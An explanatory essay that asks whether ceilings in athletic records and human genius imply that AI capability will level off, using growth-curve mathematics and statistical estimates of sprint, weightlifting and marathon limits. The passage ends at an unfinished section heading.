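# Do athletic records and human genius show that AI progress will level off?

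## What exactly is the claim, and what would make it true?

An athletic record is the best performance that officials have measured in an event, such as the shortest time over 100 metres. Records can only improve, and in many events they now improve by much smaller margins than they once did. People often infer from this that the human body has a ceiling, a level that performance approaches but does not pass. Some say the same of the mind, and hold that the greatest scientists and mathematicians were already close to the best that any thinker can be. They then infer that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), which have grown quickly, will level off too.

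The opposing view goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Many writers who predict that AI will level off are responding to Good or his successors. This has confused the debate a little, because AI could keep improving steadily forever without either exploding or levelling off.

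### The argument, step by step

1. Athletic records converge on a ceiling.
2. So does the highest human intellectual achievement.
3. AI capability is similar to both in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore AI capability will level off.

This is an argument from analogy, so it depends almost entirely on whether AI resembles people in the relevant way. Some cause must limit human performance, and the same cause, or a closely related one, must also limit AI. If sprinters are close to a ceiling because muscle and tendon can deliver only so much force, that is no evidence of a ceiling for a machine, which has neither. But if the ceiling lies in the task, as when nobody can score more than 100% on an exam, it applies to AI too. The argument also requires AI to level off at a point low enough to matter.

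### Who argues this way

*Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, by the novelist Hugh Howey, states the conclusion clearly in a few paragraphs. (An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely.) The essay doesn't mention athletes, so Howey does not assert the premise about athletic records. He starts from physics: objects have a top speed, entropy has no antidote, and the universe seems to restrict how much anyone can learn about a system, however good the instruments. He then writes that chess programs overtook human players but their improvement slowed near an Elo rating somewhere over 3,500, and that the best humans seem similarly stuck around 3,000. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them.

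That comparison, which covers a single game, is the closest he comes to saying that genius has a ceiling and that machines have one too. His conclusion is also milder than the title suggests. He thinks computers will probably hit a limit "at some multiple beyond us", and on whether they could instead improve without end he says "We do not yet know this." A limit at several times human ability would still allow machines far more capable than anyone alive.

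Howey made a bolder claim in *Limits of Knowledge*, a post from about November 2023. He guessed that humans may already have accomplished 80% of everything there is to accomplish intellectually, and expected the most advanced AIs to end up only slightly more capable than we are. He allowed that someone else might say 20%, or 1%. If the figure is 80%, what remains is a quarter of what humans have done so far; at 20% it is four times as much, and at 1% ninety-nine times. Howey (2026), in *The Limits of AI*, argued that people have come so far, from single cells to a theory of quarks, that they are probably nearer to the limit of knowledge than to complete ignorance. (He exempts creativity, which he thinks has no upper limit.) But we can't infer how much is left to learn from how far people have come without some independent idea of where the limit is.

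The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, comes closer to a mathematical version. He gives six arguments against a "singularity", by which he means machine intelligence that redesigns itself and grows exponentially. Two of them are that returns may diminish and that intelligence may have fundamental limits. But Walsh argues only against runaway growth. He expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, and he saw no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near the limit (nor much reason to think the limit is far above us). Roman Yampolskiy (2017) points this out in *The Singularity May Be Near*, before replying to Walsh and leaning towards the view that a singularity may be near. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are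 undersupported. Citing Walsh or Thorstad for the view that AI will stop near human level misrepresents their arguments.

### Shrinking gains, a ceiling, a near ceiling

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims: that gains are shrinking, that a ceiling exists, and that the ceiling is near.

Few people dispute that some ceiling exists. Howey establishes one by pointing out that the universe contains finite silicon and the sun gives off finite energy. But as a reader replied under his post, these quantities are so large that they hardly restrict AI.

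The claim also depends on which ceiling is meant. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several places where AI might stall. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Lower ceilings are set by what a given amount of matter and energy can support, by silicon chips, by neural networks as a design, and by the available training data. An AI might stall even earlier because of flaws in the system that started the process. No invention would make chaotic systems predictable, but some of the other limits hold only under stated conditions, such as the limit of silicon, which a better kind of chip would lift.

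The real argument is about how near the limit is. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, handles this question more carefully than most. It starts from the rule that nothing grows exponentially for ever, but grants that the rule settles little, since a limit that AI reaches only after using up the resources of the universe comes too late to help us. It then gives separate reasons to expect the limit at about human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude": computing power, algorithms and data will run short, experiments take time, and the world is hard to predict. Whether or not those reasons succeed, they are the right kind, because they bear on where the limit is. One commenter accepted the same flattening curve but expected it to level off far above human level.

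In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that all exponential growth eventually slows. But that doesn't tell us when, and he asks anyone who predicts a slowdown just short of some worrying level to explain what process would cause it.

### The shapes of growth

A is the level of capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A changes. K is the height of a ceiling, and k is a constant that sets the pace.

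| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A(n+1) − A(n) < A(n) − A(n−1) | Each further unit of effort n adds less than the one before |
| Ceiling | A(t) < K at all times, and A(t) → K | Capability approaches K and never passes it |
| Exponential growth | A(t) = A₀e^(kt) | Capability grows by a constant percentage in each equal period |
| Runaway growth | dA/dt = kA^m, with m at least 1 | Capability feeds its own growth, at an exponential rate or faster |
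| S-curve (logistic) | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | Growth starts almost exponentially and then slows towards K |

When the exponent m in the formula for runaway growth equals 1, growth is exponential, which can be slow. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest. The account grows exponentially, but the money takes about 70 years to double. When m is greater than 1, the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, so something in the real world must make the formula fail before then.

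When m is below 1, capability grows more slowly than exponentially, but it has no ceiling. At m = ½, doubling a system's capability less than doubles the speed of progress, and capability still grows as the square of time. Ord's table also includes m = −1, where each advance makes the next one slower. Capability then grows only as the square root of time, but it eventually passes any given level.

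The S-curve shows the reverse, because it has a ceiling but its gains don't shrink at first. When capability is at 1% of K, the term in brackets equals 0.99, so capability grows at 99% of the exponential rate. Yearly gains keep increasing until capability reaches half of K, then shrink. During the first half, progress accelerates and the ceiling has little visible effect, which is why it is so hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential using data.

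### Two series that begin alike

A small example makes the gap between "gains are shrinking" and "a ceiling exists" concrete. Imagine two research programmes that each gain 10 points and then 5. In the halving programme every gain is half the one before: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. In the harmonic programme the gains are 10 divided by 1, by 2, by 3 and so on: 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5. (Mathematicians call 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … the harmonic series.)

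| Total after | Halving programme | Harmonic programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gains | 15 | 15 |
| 3 gains | 17.5 | 18.33 |
| 10 gains | 19.98 | 29.29 |
| 1,000 gains | 20.00 | 74.85 |

The halving programme has a ceiling at 20. Each gain closes half of the remaining gap, so the total gets as close to 20 as you like but never reaches it. The gains form a convergent series, which means that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

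The harmonic programme has no ceiling, as grouping its gains shows. The third and fourth gains add up to 5.83 points, and the next four add 6.35. The next eight are each at least 10/16, so together they add at least 5, and so do the sixteen after them. This pattern continues forever, with each block twice as long as the last and adding at least 5 points, so the total eventually exceeds any limit.

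After two gains, nobody could tell the programmes apart. They differ in the ratio of each gain to the one before, which stays at ½ in the halving programme but rises from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and on towards 1 in the harmonic one. This difference is hard to see with noisy measurements and only a few data points.

A believer in levelling-off has a fair reply here. The harmonic programme does not reach 100 until its 12,367th gain, and at one gain a year that is as good as a ceiling. True enough. For practical purposes the question is what level a process reaches in the time that matters, and this depends on how often the steps come as well as on their size. (AI that speeds up its own research would shorten the wait between steps.)

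In his argument from diminishing returns, Walsh supposes that each generation of AI improves by only half as much as the last. He writes that the system would then never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence, even if it improved itself infinitely often. That limit is correct if the first improvement equals half of the starting level. If the first improvement were ten times the starting level, the system could approach twenty-one times its starting level. Halving therefore guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling's height depends on the size of the first improvement. Walsh offers halving only as a "for instance", and he gives no measurement to show that AI's gains shrink that fast.

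### Why record times always converge

The claim that record times converge is true but almost uninformative. A record time can only fall, and it cannot fall below zero. By a standard theorem, any falling sequence of positive numbers converges to a limit. The theorem requires no facts about muscles, lungs or training, so it applies equally to sprinting records and to a clerk's record time for stamping a form.

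In *No limits for Usain*, the mathematician Tony Crilly (2011) makes this point about the men's 100 metres, where Usain Bolt had lowered the record to 9.58 seconds. The theorem does not say where the limit lies, and it might be zero, which in ordinary language would mean no limit. Crilly then invents a record that starts at exactly 10 seconds in 1970 and falls by 0.1 seconds in the first decade, 0.05 in the second and 0.033 in the third, following the harmonic series. This record eventually falls below any time one can name, but it takes about 1,236 centuries to get under 9 seconds and about 1.5 × 10⁴² centuries to reach zero. The real record had recently fallen faster than the invented one, dropping by about 0.21 seconds in the decade to 2010, compared with 0.025 under the harmonic rule.

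Nobody thinks people will run 100 metres in zero seconds, so the harmonic record must fail somewhere. It fails because of physiology and physics, and the shrinking steps cannot be used to work out where. An informative claim about sprinting has to include a number. Crilly mentions 9.48 seconds, which comes from fitting a logistic curve to the records from 1912 to 2002. He warns that without a theory linking physiology to speed, all such predictions are "pie in the sky".

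The theorem proves even less about events in which records rise. A time can't fall below zero, but a long jump has no automatic upper bound. The long jump very probably does have a ceiling, but the argument for it has to rest on leg strength and gravity. Similarly, an AI's percentage score on a test can't exceed 100, but its Elo rating has no built-in maximum.

### The choice of scale

Whether returns diminish can depend on the unit used to measure performance. Suppose a runner covers 100 metres in 10 seconds, then in 5, then in 3.33, then in 2.5. The improvements in time shrink from 5 seconds to 1.67 to 0.83, but the runner's average speed rises by the same 10 metres per second each time, from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40.

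AI accuracy works the same way. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% correct gains less than one percentage point, but it cuts its errors tenfold, from one answer in 100 to one in 1,000. Someone asking a single question would barely notice the change, but it can make the model usable for tasks that require hundreds of steps in a row without a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the longest task that a model completes half the time. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps in a row with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to one half and solving for t gives a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

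| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | One error in | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 10 | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 100 | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1,000 | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 10,000 | about 6,931 |

The accuracy gains form a convergent series with a ceiling at 100%, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the last column.

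The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that a model never corrects a mistake. The same researchers found that the first assumption fails for real models. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in that test, answering without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers confirmed by planting errors in the record. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though the comparison covered at most four sizes from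 any one family. So a small gain in single-step accuracy can produce a large gain in task length, but task length can't be calculated from single-step accuracy alone.

With Elo ratings, a similar choice is easy to miss. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. If a chess program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Howey's higher figure, 3,500, is only about 17% more than his lower one, 3,000, but a player rated 3,500 would have odds of roughly 18 to 1 of beating one rated 3,000.

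Changing the scale can change whether progress appears to slow, but it doesn't always remove a ceiling. An Elo rating is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, and a number and its logarithm either both grow without bound or both fail to. So if a program's rating stops rising, its odds of winning stop rising too. With some other pairs of scales, one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord gives reliability as an example. As a machine's share of correct answers approaches 100%, the average time between its failures grows without bound.

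This weakens the case of enthusiasts as much as that of sceptics. An unbounded score on some measure need not mean unbounded intelligence, and people disagree about what a measure of intelligence should count. Kevin Kelly (2017), in an essay for *WIRED*, denied that intelligence is a single quantity, and the AI researcher François Chollet measures it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it has. One widely used measure for AI is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Ord notes that a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

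## Are athletic records approaching a ceiling?

Record times must converge on some limit, and statisticians have two main ways of estimating where it is and how far athletes still are from it. Some fit a curve to the history of a record and see where it flattens. Others collect thousands of top performances from one period and measure how quickly they become rarer towards the very best.

### Fitting a curve to past records

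Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, collected 3,263 world records from all 147 measurable Olympic events. The records date from 1896 to 2007 and cover athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting. The researchers fitted them with curves of the form

y(t) = Δe^(−at) + b

where y is the record at time t and a sets how sharply the curve bends. As t grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the record approaches b, its ceiling. If Δ is positive the curve falls, as race times do, and if Δ is negative it rises, as throwing distances do.

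A single curve rarely fits a whole century, because new training methods, equipment or drugs can set records moving again. Berthelot and colleagues therefore split each event into periods with a separate curve for each, a pattern they call piecewise exponential decay. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit the curve to the first three records in an event.
2. Add the next record and fit again, noting each time how closely the curve follows the data. Where the fit is at its best before getting worse, end the period and start a new one. (A period needs at least three records and six years.)
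3. Take the curve for the latest period and read off its ceiling, b.
4. Solve the equation for the year in which the record comes within 0.05% of b. Over 100 metres, 0.05% is about half a hundredth of a second.
5. Repeat the calculation with 10,000 random variations of the fitted values, to see how uncertain the answer is.

Most events needed two or three periods, which lasted 26 years on average, and the curves accounted for about 91% of the variation in the records. Records stood at about 75% of their estimated ceilings in 1896 and 99% in 2007. For the forecast, the researchers dropped 22 events, mostly in weightlifting, because the rules had changed too much. About 13% of the other 125 records were already within 0.05% of their ceilings. Half would reach that point by 2027 and 90% by 2068 if conditions stayed the same. The researchers summarize this as half of all records not improving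 by more than 0.05%, but their calculation supports that only for the years after 2027, not for the twenty years before.

The 2027 date has a wide 95% interval, from 2002 to 2120. The ceilings are also uncertain by about ±2.3%, more than twice the 1% improvement that supposedly remains. Even a 1% improvement is not negligible, since the men's 100 metres record improved by about 2% in the decade to 2010.

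The formula also limits how much future improvement the curve can predict. Berthelot and colleagues set Δ equal to the difference between the first and last records of the period instead of estimating it from the data. The curve's total improvement, past and future, therefore can't exceed the improvement the record has already made. Suppose a record falls from 10.0 to 9.8 seconds, so that Δ is 0.2. If the curve starts at 10.0, its ceiling has to be 9.8, which someone has already run. To have a ceiling of 9.7, it would have to start at 9.9 and miss the first record by a tenth of a second. The better the curve fits the first record, the less room it leaves for new ones, so the 99% figure comes partly from the choice of formula.

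Even with Δ left free, every curve of this type has a ceiling, so a close fit can't show that the records have one. Berthelot's doctoral thesis, *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* (2013), lists the alternatives that researchers have tried. Most are S-curves, which also have ceilings. The exception is a straight line, which eventually predicts 100-metre times of zero and then less than zero. This is a good reason to reject the line as a long-run forecast, but it doesn't help in choosing between curves that level off at different values.

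*From Oxford to Hawaii* (Desgorces, Berthelot and colleagues, 2008) found the same pattern in ten long-established outdoor events, including speed skiing and sailing across the Atlantic. A yacht's crossing time depends heavily on its design and on the wind, so the pattern doesn't point specifically to human physiology either.

Another estimate illustrates how much the answer depends on the data and the fitting method. Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games*, also assumed that performances approach a limit exponentially, but he used Olympic winners instead of world records. For each possible limit, he calculated what fraction of the remaining gap the winners closed from one Games to the next. He then chose the limit for which these fractions looked most like draws from a normal distribution. For the men's 100 metres he got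 8.28 seconds, which is 1.3 seconds faster than Bolt's record. Adding the silver and bronze medallists raised the estimate to 8.80. For the women's race, he couldn't statistically exclude a limit of zero. Radicchi warns that his sprint estimates are probably less accurate than the rest, because early Olympic timing was unreliable. But even in the men's 400 metres, which he uses to demonstrate the method, every limit from 31.03 to 43.09 seconds was compatible with the data at the usual 5% level.

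All these forecasts also depend on conditions staying the same. Berthelot writes in his thesis that a new technology or social change may start a new period, as erythropoietin (EPO), a drug that boosts red blood cell production, did in cycling. Since periods last about 26 years on average, a new one could easily begin before a twenty-year forecast ends. *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women* (Emig and Adam, 2024) describes two decades of stagnation in running records that ended when endurance improved again, presumably with help from technology.

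### What a plateau looks like in animals

A record can only improve or stay the same, so a long wait for a new one might mean a ceiling or just bad luck. Each year's best speed is more informative because it can get worse as well as better. If it shows no upward trend for several decades, performance has levelled off, at least for now.

Denny (2008), in *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans*, looked for such plateaus in greyhounds, thoroughbred horses and people, and found them in the dogs and horses. Greyhounds stopped getting faster in the 1970s. According to Live Science's *Kentucky Derby Horses More Fragile, But Not Faster*, winning times in the three most famous American horse races levelled off from 1949 in the Kentucky Derby, 1971 in the Preakness Stakes and 1973 in the Belmont Stakes. Denny estimated that the fastest possible thoroughbred would run only 0.5 to 1% faster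 than thoroughbreds already had. Breeders had strong incentives to produce faster animals and more animals to choose from than before, so lack of effort doesn't obviously explain the plateau.

The human data were less clear. Women's best sprint speeds had stopped rising in the 1970s, but men's were still rising at every distance. Denny used three statistical models to estimate the limit for the 100 metres at 9.48 seconds for men and 10.39 for women. (The journal first gave the women's figure as 10.19 in its news item, *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s*, and later corrected it.) He urged caution about all such extrapolations and stressed that nobody knew which part of physiology sets the limit.

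It is less clear than it seemed that racehorses have reached a ceiling. Dell'Amore (2015) reported in *National Geographic* that British sprint horses had improved their times by more than a second between 1997 and 2012, though horses running longer distances had improved only slightly. Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, investigated whether breeding was responsible. They combined pedigrees with 692,534 performances by 76,960 horses to separate inherited speed from the effects of age, trainer and ground. Inheritance accounted for only about 12% of the variation in speed in sprints and middle-distance races, and 7% in long ones. But horses were still getting genetically faster at all distances. In sprints the gain was 0.009 yards per second each year, or roughly 0.05% for a horse that covers 18 yards a second.

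This doesn't flatly contradict Denny, who studied American races over middle distances. British horses improved more slowly at those distances, but their gain of 0.006 yards per second a year still adds up to about 1% in thirty years. A trend that small is easy to miss in a race held once a year on ground that changes with the weather. Sharman and Wilson attribute the slow pace to low heritability and long generations, and suspect breeders select for speed less strictly than people had assumed. If so, the apparent plateau in horses may reflect breeding practices as much as physical limits.

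### Records become rarer even when nobody improves

Berthelot and colleagues also counted how often records fell. They found about 0.72 new records per event each year in the early 1970s, but only 0.17 by the end of their data. The average improvement also shrank, from 2.4% in the first thirty years to 1.0% in the last ten. Records become rarer over time even if nothing about the athletes changes, so fewer new records don't by themselves show that a ceiling is near.

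To see why, imagine that equally good athletes make a series of independent attempts, with no ties. The first attempt is automatically a record. The second beats it with probability ½. The third is the best of the three with probability ⅓, since each of the three is equally likely to be the best. In general, attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in n attempts is

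1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This is the harmonic series again. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012), a review of the mathematics of records, uses it as the starting point for judging whether a real sequence of records needs an explanation beyond chance.

| Attempts | Expected records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 12,367 | 10.0 |

About half of the records expected in the first hundred attempts come in the first seven. After that, the waits between records get longer, even though the athletes are as good as they were at the start.

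The calculation uses only the order of the results, not their size, so the expected number of records is the same whether or not performance has a ceiling. We therefore can't tell from counting records whether a ceiling exists, but counting them can help show whether athletes are improving. According to Wergen, if the average level rises by the same amount every year, the chance of a record falls at first but then settles at a constant value above zero. If the record rate keeps falling towards zero, steady improvement of that kind has probably stopped.

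A rough calculation along these lines suggests that athletes, or their equipment, were still getting better in 2007. With no improvement and the same number of attempts each year, an event that began in 1896 would have had less than a 1% chance of a new record that year. Participation has grown, of course, and more attempts mean more chances. The number of Olympic competitors rose by about 3.5% a year between 1896 and 2004, and if attempts in each event had grown at that rate, chance alone would produce about 0.035 records per event each year. The actual rate of 0.17 was almost five times as high. (Some events were new, and records come easily in a new event, so the true difference is smaller.)

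Gembris and colleagues, whose work Wergen summarises, used the same idea to separate chance from progress in track and field. For each event, they estimated the average and spread of athletes' performances. They then calculated what records to expect from random draws from an unchanging normal distribution and compared these with the real records. In 50% to 80% of events, they could not rule out that athletes' abilities had stayed constant and the new records were due to luck.

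Failing to rule out luck is weak evidence that nobody improved, because a small improvement is hard to detect in a short series. Even constant ability wouldn't imply a ceiling on records. The comparison model uses a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so athletes in it would keep breaking records forever, at longer and longer intervals.

The progress that Gembris and colleagues did find often came in jumps, especially in long-distance running and throwing. The 5,000 and 10,000 metres records improved dramatically after EPO arrived, and throwers set almost no records once urine tests could detect anabolic steroids. Wergen argues that the arrival or prohibition of drugs probably explains these jumps best, because better training and nutrition or a growing population should have improved results gradually.

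### Estimating the limit from thousands of performances

A record history also contains very little data, only about nine records per period in Berthelot's study. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample, uses many excellent performances that were not records.

The method starts by picking a high threshold and keeping only the performances above it. Under fairly general conditions, the share of these that beat the threshold by more than an amount y is approximately

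(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ is a scale, measured in the same units as the performances, and γ is the extreme-value index, which describes how the best performances thin out. If γ is positive, they thin out slowly, and some small share lies beyond any level, however high. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which falls faster but never reaches zero. If γ is negative, the expression in brackets reaches zero at y = σ/|γ|. Nothing lies beyond that point, so the ceiling is the threshold plus σ/|γ|.

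If γ = −0.2, the formula becomes (1 − 0.2y/σ)⁵, and the ceiling is 5σ above the threshold. Only one in 32 of the selected performances gets more than halfway from the threshold to the ceiling, and about one in 1,000 gets more than three-quarters of the way. Performances close to the ceiling are so rare that even a large sample may contain none. The estimate of the ceiling therefore depends on assuming that the pattern seen among the top performances continues beyond the best one.

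Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, applied the theory to 25,244 times run by 5,618 men and 11,654 times run by 2,528 women between 1991 and 2023. They used up to five yearly best times for each athlete. Their calculation can be followed on a graph:

1. Convert the times into speeds, so that a better performance is a larger number.
2. Estimate γ from the fastest 5% or so. It came out at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, so both distributions have an endpoint.
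3. Rank the speeds from the fastest down and raise each rank to the power −γ, which for men is 0.20. Rank 1 stays at 1, rank 32 becomes 2, rank 243 becomes 3 and rank 1,024 becomes 4.
4. Plot speed against these transformed ranks. If the theory holds, the points lie close to a straight line. Extend it to zero and read off the speed there.

The points lay close to a line for both sexes. Extending the lines to zero gives a top speed of 37.72 km/h for men, or 9.54 seconds over the distance, and 35.00 km/h for women, or 10.29 seconds. Because the choice of 5% was somewhat arbitrary, Einmahl and He repeated the estimate with shares from 3% to 7% and took the median.

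| 100 metres | World record | Estimated limit | 95% lower bound on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

The estimates are precise partly because the model gives each sprinter a personal limit and takes the fastest of those limits as the ultimate record. Allowing for differences between sprinters reduced the variance of the estimates by roughly 35% compared with treating all the times as draws from a single distribution.

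The 9.56 seconds is a best guess, and Einmahl and He write that someone could well beat it. Their more cautious figure is 9.49, only 0.09 seconds faster than Bolt's record. The women's limit is less certain, partly because the sample is smaller. Florence Griffith Joyner set the women's record in 1988, before the period the sample covers. Her time is faster than the sample's best, 10.54, but still within the estimated limit.

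These results look very different from the curve-fitting estimates:

| Study | Data | Men's limit | Women's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicchi | Olympic champions | 8.28 s | 9.72 s |
| Radicchi | All Olympic medallists | 8.80 s | 9.64 s |
| Denny | Best speed of each year | 9.48 s | 10.39 s |
| Einmahl and He | Thousands of top times | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |

Einmahl and He provide the best evidence here on how fast someone could run now, under current conditions. They have far more data, and they can check the straight-line pattern before extending it. But their question is narrow, because a different pool of sprinters or a better shoe would change the distribution and could move its endpoint. Radicchi's figures are about the distant future, for which nobody has good data. It is reasonable to conclude that the men's 100 metres record is close to its present ceiling, but there is much less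 reason to think the ceiling will stay where it is.

### When a record isn't a measure of ability

Sprinters in a big final usually run as fast as they can, so their times are a fair measure of their ability. Weightlifters choose the weight before each attempt, so their results can understate what they can do. A lifter who succeeds at 185 kg and then fails at 190 kg gets a result of 185 kg, although 188 kg might have been possible.

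In *How much can a human being lift?*, Leonelli (2026) therefore tried to estimate the ability behind the results, using 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes at 141 international competitions from 2017 to 2026. His model assumes that every lifter has a true maximum on each day, defined as the weight at which a first attempt would succeed half the time. He estimates this maximum from whether each attempt succeeds and from the weight chosen, because lifters know roughly how strong they are. The chosen weight is often the more useful evidence. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeds about six times in ten whether the lifter adds 2 kg or 10 kg, presumably because those who add 10 kg have more strength in reserve.

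Leonelli then applied extreme-value theory to the estimated maximums to calculate the probability that strength has a ceiling. Einmahl and He's method, by contrast, starts from a negative index, which implies a ceiling. For men, the probability was above 99.9% in both Olympic lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk. For women, it was 96% in the snatch and 94% in the clean and jerk.

For men weighing 110 kg, the ceilings were 1 to 3% above the heaviest lifts since 2019. For women weighing 86 kg, they were 12% and 16% above. It makes sense that the less certain ceilings are also more distant, because the distance depends on σ/|γ|, which grows without limit as γ approaches zero, where the ceiling disappears.

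When Leonelli fitted the same distribution to the best lifts alone, the men's ceilings came out 6 and 12 kg higher. A successful lift shows that the athlete can manage at least that much, but it also takes timing and luck, so his best lift tends to overstate what he could do reliably.

Competition results can't show how far below their limits lifters choose their weights, which is the weak point of the analysis. Leonelli therefore estimated how much luck affects an attempt from separate evidence on how consistent a lifter's maximal strength is from one test to the next.

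Like the sprint limits, these ceilings apply to present conditions. Leonelli left out results from before 2017, partly because of doping. When testers retested stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics, they found 61 violations in weightlifting, 34 of them by medallists. The heaviest women's lifts on record at a bodyweight of 86 kg date from 2009 and 2012, and nobody has come close to them since.

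## Have predicted athletic ceilings held?

Statisticians published some athletic ceilings long enough ago that we can check them against later results. Most still stand, though some were so generous that nobody has come near them. In the men's marathon, however, runners have beaten one published limit by more than four minutes, and forecasters keep replacing their old limits with faster ones.

### The marathon limit of 2006

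In 2006 the men's marathon record was 2:04:55, set by Paul Tergat of Kenya in Berlin three years earlier. *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006) estimated how far this and other records could still fall by applying extreme-value theory to athletes' personal bests, including those of 1,546 male marathon runners. Tilburg University, where Einmahl and Magnus were professors, announced in a press release that marathon runners could improve the record by no more than 49 seconds, which puts the limit at 2:04:06.

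When Einmahl and Magnus published the paper in a journal in 2008, the limit was still 2:04:06, according to *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017), a bachelor's thesis that repeated the analysis with newer results. Haile Gebrselassie of Ethiopia had already run 2:04:26, only 20 seconds slower. Dennis Kimetto of Kenya ran 2:02:57 in 2014. On 26 April 2026 Sabastian Sawe, also of Kenya, won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, and World Athletics, the sport's governing body, confirmed the record that July in *Ratified* (2026). A runner on pace for 2:04:06 would have been about 1.6 km from the finish when Sawe crossed the line. The all-time list in NBC Sports' *Sabastian Sawe runs first sub-2-hour marathon race, shatters world record in London* (2026) includes four men who beat the supposed limit in that race.

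Part of the explanation is statistical. Einmahl and Magnus estimated the extreme-value index γ for the men's marathon at −0.27, the most negative value in any men's event they studied. With twelve more years of results, Gruisen estimated it at −0.17. This change alone puts the ceiling about 1.6 times as far above the threshold. Gruisen put the limit at 1:59:55, with a 95% interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. Sawe ran 25 seconds faster than that estimate, but his time was well within the interval.

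Gruisen did worse with the women's marathon. He put the limit at 2:15:17, only 8 seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's record from 2003. By the end of 2019 the record was down to 2:14:04, and in 2024 Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:56, far outside his interval. (A doping ban has since cast doubt on her time.)

### A limit that recedes

Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University, instead fitted a curve to the official marathon records since 1950 in *A Statistical Timetable for the Sub–2-Hour Marathon* (2019). The curve is an exponential that flattens towards a limit. He then added lines for different odds. A race on a given date has a 10% chance of producing a faster time than the one on the 1-in-10 line for that date.

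The predicted date of a two-hour marathon depends heavily on the odds chosen. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* lists the dates on which the lines reach two hours: January 2013 at 1 in 100, May 2032 at 1 in 10 and March 2054 at 1 in 4. The 1-in-10 line eventually flattens at 1:58:05, which the university described as likely the fastest time that any living human will be able to run. But 1:58:05 isn't a strict ceiling, because under the model each race would still have a 10% chance of beating it after the line flattens, and ten such races would have a 65% chance of producing at least one faster time.

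Angus has updated the limit twice in Monash Lens, first in *Marathon under two hours is closer than ever* and then, after Sawe's run, in *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*.

| Year of estimate | Record at the time | Angus's limit | Odds attached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 1 in 10 | 3 min 34 s |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 1 in 4 | 4 min 55 s |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | Not stated | 5 min 30 s |

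Since the first estimate, the record has fallen by a little over two minutes and the estimated limit by just over four. On these figures, the gap between them has grown by about two minutes.

The 2019 and 2023 limits use different odds, which makes the change between them look smaller than it was. A time with a 1-in-10 chance of being beaten is faster than one with a 1-in-4 chance, so the 2023 limit at the original odds would have been even faster than 1:55:40. The dates can be compared directly at 1-in-4 odds, where the predicted first marathon under two hours moved from March 2054 to March 2027 after only two new records. The fitted curve is nearly flat around two hours, so lowering it slightly moves the date when it crosses that mark by decades.

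Angus's model predicted the next marathon record much better than the ultimate limit. After Sawe's run, he used only records up to 2023 to calculate that the chance of someone breaking two hours that day was about 1 in 4, and the chance of a 1:59:30 was 1 in 7.4. But he acknowledges that new records have a large effect on his forecasts and that the limit may lie hundreds of years in the future.

### Letting the ceiling move

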